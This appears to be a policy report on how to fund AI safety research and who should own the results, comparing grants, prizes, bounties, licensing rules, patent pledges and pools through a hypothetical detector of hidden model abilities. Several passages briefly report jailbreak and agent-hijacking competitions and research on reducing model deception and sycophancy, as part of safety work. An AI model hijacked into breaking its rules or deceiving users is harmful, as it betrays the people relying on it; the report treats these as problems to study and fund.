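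Public provision could also lead developers to spend less on safety. If a government institute gives away a test that a developer would have built for £1 million, the developer may spend that money on something else. Evidence from research in general is mixed but fairly reassuring. A 2000 literature review by Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole found that about a third of studies reported public money replacing private money. More recently, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen found that when changes in defence spending raised government-funded research by 10%, companies increased their own by 5–6%.

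Nobody appears to have measured whether publicly funded AI safety research replaces private work or encourages it, and the answer probably depends on the kind of result. A free testing framework replaces software that developers would have written, but it can also encourage private work, as when Anthropic built Petri on Inspect, a publicly funded framework. Published test scores should encourage private spending, because customers and governments can see which developer improved. Public research is least likely to replace private work that developers have little reason to do, such as measuring harm to people who don't use the product.

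### Rewards that need no ownership

Governments and charities can pay for research without giving anyone the right to exclude others.

| Reward | When the money arrives | Who pays for failed attempts | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Before or during the work | The funder | Open questions, and teams without savings |
| Prize | After a judged result | The competitors | A goal that judges can recognise |
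| Bounty | After each accepted finding | The searchers | Many small findings, such as flaws |
| Purchase commitment | When a product meets a set standard | The supplier | Costly products with few certain buyers |

Grants are the most common way to fund AI safety research. Their main weakness is that teams get paid whether or not anyone can use the results.

Prizes put that risk on the competitors. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, awarded $250,000 in 2025 for new safety tests through a competition called SafeBench. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs won one of its $50,000 first prizes for AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents. They had already released it in 2024, when they couldn't have counted on winning, so the prize may have done more to publicise the test than to motivate them to build it.

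DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge combined prize money with a duty to share. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025 with systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. Together they found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. All seven agreed to publish their systems as open source, and four did so on the day of the results. The subject was software security more than AI safety, but the design would work for any safety problem that organisers can score, such as detecting a hidden trigger in a model.

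Bounties attract many people for little money, and together they can try more approaches than a team of salaried testers probably could. When Anthropic invited the public to break a new set of safeguards in February 2025, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 conversations. Four of them passed all eight levels, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. In a competition that Gray Swan ran with AISI's support that spring, people tried about 1.8 million times to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 attempts succeeded.

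A bounty doesn't guarantee that findings will be shared widely. OpenAI's 2025 bounties for defeating its safeguards on biology, worth up to $25,000, required participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Confidentiality is sensible for dangerous findings, but it means OpenAI learns something its rivals don't. A public funder could instead require that every affected developer receive the findings.

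A purchase commitment is a promise to buy something that doesn't yet exist. In 2009 governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries, and manufacturers then supplied enough to immunise more than 150 million children. The British government announced a similar commitment of up to £100 million for AI hardware in November 2025. No government appears to have made one for a safety tool. A chip that can prove which model ran on it would be a good candidate, because a promised purchase could replace some of the exclusivity that investors would otherwise demand. It is difficult to write a standard for the product early enough to motivate anyone and precisely enough that a useless product can't meet it.

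### When AI agents do the research

The discussion so far assumes that people do the research and need a reason to do it, but that assumption is weakening. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

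When a failure is measurable, an agent can try a method, check the score and try another, thousands of times. It has no such score to guide it in deciding which failures matter or noticing that a test measures the wrong thing.

US patent law treats results produced by AI differently from those produced by people. The Federal Circuit held in *Thaler v. Vidal* in 2022 that an inventor must be a human being. Under the patent office's November 2025 guidance, examiners should regard AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and ask whether a person conceived the invention, meaning formed a definite idea of the complete thing. This replaced guidance from 2024, under which they asked whether a person contributed significantly to an invention made with AI.

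The UK Supreme Court adopted the same rule in December 2023, in another case involving Stephen Thaler, the computer scientist who had named his machine as the inventor. It left open whether a person who used AI as a tool could claim the invention. A researcher who suggests a mechanism and has agents test it probably qualifies in both countries. One who only types "make this model less sycophantic" and receives a working method probably doesn't in the US, and may not in the UK. Examiners in both countries usually accept the names on the form without investigating who devised the invention, so the question may only come up years later, in court.

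The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally don't make someone the author of what an AI system produces, although people can hold copyright in the parts they write or creatively arrange. British law has protected computer-generated works without a human author since 1988, treating whoever arranged for the work to be created as its author, but the government has consulted on ending this protection.

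Under these rules, a university may have nothing to patent if no person invented a method. The government may then also have no licence or march-in rights, because the Bayh–Dole Act covers only inventions that the law could protect. Open licences weaken too. The GPL's duty to share source code depends on copyright, so a company could ignore it for code with no legal author. Trade-secret law doesn't require a human author, so it still protects a method that its holder keeps secret. As AI agents do more of the work, the choice will increasingly be between publishing a result and keeping it secret, and a contractual duty to release results will do more than any rule about ownership.

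Cheap research also weakens the usual argument for exclusivity, which is that someone must recover the cost. Suppose AI agents could build a test for £50,000 that used to cost £2 million, and that the test is worth £500,000 to a developer. Any developer would pay to have its own built, so an exclusive licence would serve no purpose. Public money should move towards work whose cost falls much less, such as training large models, collecting data from people and checking that a method works. Access to strong models may become the scarcest input, because developers can use their unreleased models for research before anyone outside can.

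Rewards that don't depend on ownership, such as bounties and prizes, will also need to change. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their bounty for security flaws after a flood of worthless AI-written reports. Organisers of bounties could charge a small refundable deposit or require a demonstration that a computer can check. Prizes may go to whoever can afford the most computing power, unless organisers cap it.

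AI agents could weaken academic credit more than any other incentive to produce safety research. Researchers release their work freely because papers help them get jobs and grants, but a paper that an agent can write in a day will help less with both. Universities and funders could give more weight to work that stays difficult, such as replicating someone else's result, finding a fault in a widely used test or keeping a tool working for years.

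## Five ownership rules applied to the same project

Suppose a university team wins a £1 million public grant and develops a detector for hidden abilities, like the one in the earlier examples. The team also writes code to run it and builds a secret test set to measure how well such detectors work. The project and its figures are invented. Suppose too that the method is specific enough to patent, since otherwise the university would have little to license except the code.

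### Who could use the detector

Under the first rule, the university owns everything and gives one frontier developer an exclusive licence. Academics elsewhere could probably still use the method. *In The Public Interest* (Contreras, 2023) compares 220 university licences, most of them biomedical, signed before and after March 2007, when 11 universities and a medical colleges' association published recommended terms. The share that reserved research rights for all non-profit organisations rose from 43% to 73%. But none of the 220 included a recommended clause allowing outsiders to use the technology for quality control and verification, which a company that tests AI models for a fee would need.

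Under the second rule, the university sells a non-exclusive licence to any developer that wants one. Some developers won't pay. *University Technology Licensing Program Business Review Request* (Murray, 2021) gives the US Justice Department's view of a plan by 15 universities to license patents together. The universities had told the department that some companies preferred their own alternatives even when the university's technology was better, and that others used university technology without paying. The universities had an interest in saying this, but it is plausible. Unpaid use would reduce the university's income but not safety, since the detector works equally well either way.

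The third rule leaves title with the university but makes it publish the code under a permissive licence. Anyone can then use it.

The fourth rule shares the results only within a closed forum. In April 2026 Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the biotechnology company Genentech announced a similar arrangement for patents, the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL). Members pay $25,000 a year and may use one another's patents on foundation models (large general-purpose models) and supporting software (Scherer, *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*, 2026). OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI were not members. Members can't sub-license these rights (CMS, *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models*, 2026), so a member presumably couldn't pass its permission on to an outside evaluator.

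Closed forums can also share information. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three companies used the Frontier Model Forum to help detect Chinese competitors that were extracting results from their models. That threat came from outside the group, and members may be slower to share a detector that could show one of their own models hides something.

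Under the fifth rule, the government owns the results and an agency decides who gets them.

| Rule | Who may use the method and code | Who may use the test set | When | Who maintains the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University title, exclusive licence | The licensee; often non-profit researchers, for the method only | The licensee, if the licence includes it | After 6 months | The licensee, while it benefits |
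| University title, paid licences | Any developer that pays | Anyone who buys access | After 9 months, because each developer negotiates separately | The university, if fees cover the cost |
| University title, duty of open release | Anyone | A public institute, if the funder exempts the questions from release | After 2 months | Nobody, unless the funder pays |
| Closed forum | Members | Members, who could train on it | After 3 months | Members, or staff they hire |
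| Government ownership | Anyone the agency allows | The agency, on any model it can reach | After 8 months, following official review | The agency, while its budget lasts |

Of the five rules, open release provides least well for maintenance. Companies sometimes pay for the upkeep of open tools through a neutral body. In December 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block gave software and specifications for AI agents to a new Agentic AI Foundation, whose eight founding platinum members were each listed at $350,000 (Willison, 2025). The foundation had 305 members by October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). But its members sell or use agents and need them to work together, whereas a detector that a few safety teams run would attract much less money.

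### A simple model of the difference

A short formula makes the comparison more precise:

value = sum over developers of B × p × (1 − d/L)

B is the benefit when one developer adopts the method, p is the chance that it does, d is the delay before it can start using the method, and L is the method's useful life. Both d and L are in months. A developer that gets the method halfway through its life receives half the benefit. Suppose there are five developers, B is £1 million and L is 24 months. Open release, with p at 0.8 and a two-month delay, gives 5 × £1 million × 0.8 × (1 − 2/24), or about £3.7 million.

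The table applies the same formula to the other rules, assuming three of the five developers are in the closed forum. The table covers the method and code but not the test set, which would lose value if everyone had it.

| Rule | Developers with access | p | d (months) | Value if L = 12 | Value if L = 24 | Value if L = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 5 | 0.8 | 2 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
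| Closed forum | 3 | 0.8 | 3 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 22.8 |
| Government ownership | 5 | 0.6 | 8 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 26.0 |
| Paid licences | 5 | 0.5 | 9 | 6.3 | 15.6 | 21.3 |
| Exclusive licence | 1 | 0.95 | 6 | 4.8 | 7.1 | 8.6 |

If the method lasts 24 months, the exclusive licence produces less than the £1 million the public spent. It would beat open release only if exclusivity raised B more than fivefold, for example because the licensee turned a rough prototype into something far better than any developer would otherwise have. B would have to rise sevenfold for a method that lasts a year, and at least about fourfold however long the method lasts.

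How long the method stays useful matters most under the slower rules. If it stays useful for less than about 11 months, paid licences do worse than an exclusive one, because most of that time passes while lawyers negotiate. Beyond about 28 months, government ownership scores higher than the closed forum, because reaching all five developers outweighs the longer wait. A forum that all five developers joined would score 35.0, almost as much as open release, though it would still exclude university researchers and small companies.

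The adoption figures are guesses, and the 0.95 for an exclusive licensee is probably too high. *Shirking, Sharing Risk, and Shelving* (Thursby, Thursby and Dechenaux, 2005) drew on a survey of 112 companies that license university inventions, and the companies said 46% of those inventions failed. Replacing the 0.95 with a 54% success rate would cut the exclusive licence to 4.1. Many of the inventions needed clinical trials, however, so software should do better.

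The p of 0.8 for open release may also be too high. The licensing offices said 71% of licensed inventions needed the inventor's help during development, though the companies put it at 40%. Inventors who expect royalties have a reason to answer a licensee's questions, but nobody pays them to help strangers who download the code. If p fell to 0.4, open release would score 18.3, below both the closed forum and government ownership. It would still beat the exclusive licence unless p fell below about 0.16.

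### When development is expensive

The formula leaves out the cost of turning the team's prototype into a tool that developers can rely on. If the funder pays this cost under every rule, it reduces all the values equally and the ranking of the rules stays the same.

Suppose the funder doesn't pay for the work, which costs £1.2 million, and everyone can copy the result for free. No developer would do the work alone, because even one that kept the whole benefit of its own use would gain only about £920,000. An exclusive licence for one developer wouldn't solve this unless the licensee also gained customers from its rivals, because its own use would be worth at most £750,000.

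An independent company with the exclusive right to sell the tool might recover the £1.2 million, because its customers would get up to £1.56 million of benefit on the figures for paid licences. Open release would produce no tool. The ranking of the rules therefore changes if developing the tool costs between roughly £0.9 million and £1.6 million, provided the company can charge customers nearly the full benefit.

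If the funder can find the £1.2 million, it would do better to pay for the work itself and release the tool. That would create a net value of about £2.5 million, compared with less than £0.4 million through the independent company. The case for exclusivity therefore holds only if the grant budget stops at the prototype. If finishing the tool cost more than £1.6 million, the independent company would lose money too, and finishing it would require public funding or a group of developers.

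### Patent pledges and defensive publication

A university that keeps a patent on the detector can still promise not to enforce it. Contreras and colleagues keep a database of more than 300 patent pledges. A pledge's value depends on its wording, as one from an AI company shows.

OpenAI promises in *Our approach to patents* (2025) to use its patents only defensively, with exceptions for anyone who makes a patent claim against it, helps someone else do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users". MBHB's *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024) argues that these exceptions are so broad that little of the promise remains. A competitor that takes OpenAI's customers arguably harms OpenAI, and so does an evaluator that publishes an embarrassing flaw. The pledge may not be legally binding either, according to the intellectual property professor quoted in Syracuse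 University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge*, and it leaves OpenAI free to enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and contracts. Courts have had little chance to settle such questions. The UK High Court was the first to analyse a patent pledge, in Moderna's dispute with Pfizer and BioNTech over COVID-19 vaccines.

A clear pledge can also fail because nobody notices it. Between 2008 and 2011, 13 companies including IBM, Sony and Bosch promised free use of 248 environmental technology patents through the Eco-Patent Commons. The promise did not increase how often later patents cited them. None of the inventors who had cited one and answered a survey knew that it was free to use. The companies had published little beyond the patents, and the scheme didn't track who used them. By July 2017, 82% of the underlying patents or applications were no longer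 in force, many because the owner had stopped paying renewal fees.

Harvard, MIT and Stanford made a similar promise in April 2020, announcing that they would quickly grant free, non-exclusive licences for COVID-19 technology, and 21 other institutions followed. Contreras notes that it is unclear how many licences resulted.

The university should name the detector's patent in the pledge, make the pledge irrevocable and binding on any later owner, and avoid exceptions that depend on whether a user has caused "harm". It should also put the pledge in the code repository, where engineers will see it.

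Defensive publication costs less than a pledge, because the university never applies for a patent. The team publishes a dated description of the method in enough detail for a skilled person to reproduce it. Nobody who applies later can validly claim the same method. For four decades, until 1998, IBM printed a bulletin of inventions it had decided not to patent, largely for this purpose.

Most AI safety researchers already make their work harder for others to patent when they post a paper, even if they don't mean to. They could get more protection by also describing obvious variations, such as running the detector on several layers of a model at once, since someone could otherwise patent those. Publication doesn't affect an application that someone else filed earlier, and it doesn't help if the patent examiner never finds the paper. It also soon ends the university's chance to patent the work,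 so it suits only projects that nobody intends to license.

### Pools

A patent pool lets users obtain many owners' patents through one agreement. The 15 universities' plan, the University Technology Licensing Program, covers patents on self-driving vehicles, connected devices and large-scale data processing. Each university licenses the patents it contributes exclusively to the pool, which sells non-exclusive licences to companies. A company can license the whole collection or only part of it. Members can still use their patents for research and let other research institutions do the same.

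Murray accepted the universities' argument that a single patent can be valuable in medicine, while a useful product in the physical sciences may need hundreds. AI resembles the physical sciences in this respect, so a company that ignored one university's detector might pay for a package of 50 methods. The pool excludes patents that could substitute for one another, because rivals who sold them jointly could raise the price. The Justice Department said in 2021 that it did not intend to challenge the plan. The programme doesn't appear to have published how many licences it has sold.

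SAIL charges a flat fee and no royalties. Its members' contributions are very unequal. IBM holds about 60% of the patents likely to qualify, Microsoft 32% and Anthropic 0.3%, according to Scherer. ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group* reports that members have filed or acquired more than 33,000 patents since 2019. The number they share is probably much smaller, since only about 4% of IBM's portfolio and 3% of Microsoft's would qualify.

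A university that joined SAIL would license its detector patent to the other members and get access to their patents. But the licence excludes hardware, user applications and uses of a model in a particular field, so it might not cover a version of the detector built for hospital chatbots. It also does little for developers outside SAIL, which was still looking for members at the end of May (Scherer, 2026, *Microsoft's Choi says AI needs new IP playbook*).

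### Taking back a licence that nobody uses

An exclusive licensee may do nothing with an invention because its plans changed or because it only wanted to keep the invention from competitors. In the surveys that Thursby and colleagues used, 18% of university offices reported trouble with companies shelving inventions despite contract terms meant to prevent it. When offices ended a licence, 78% said the reason was missed payments or development duties.

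Thursby and colleagues worked out which licence terms deter which kind of shelving. An annual fee gives a company that has lost interest a reason to return the licence. A company that wants to block its rivals may be willing to pay that fee, so the university may need to charge a large upfront payment. The university can also set technical milestones and credibly threaten to license someone else if the company misses them. Such terms could make government march-in unnecessary, but only 21% of the licences Contreras read penalised missed milestones.

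The deadlines have to be much shorter for AI than for drugs. Suppose the detector's licensee does nothing, the licence lapses after a year, and the university publishes the code two months later. On the figures above, the public gets 16.7 units of value instead of 36.7. If the licence lapses after six months, the public gets 26.7. A three-year milestone, which might be reasonable for a drug, would outlast the detector's useful life.

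The contract should also specify what the university gets back if the licence ends. If it gets back only the patent, it has a two-year-old prototype and the company keeps every improvement it made. The university could require the company to deposit its working code with a third party every few months, for release if the licence ends early. It should also make sure the licence does not stop its own team from publishing the method, because a developer that has read the paper can start work the day the licence lapses.
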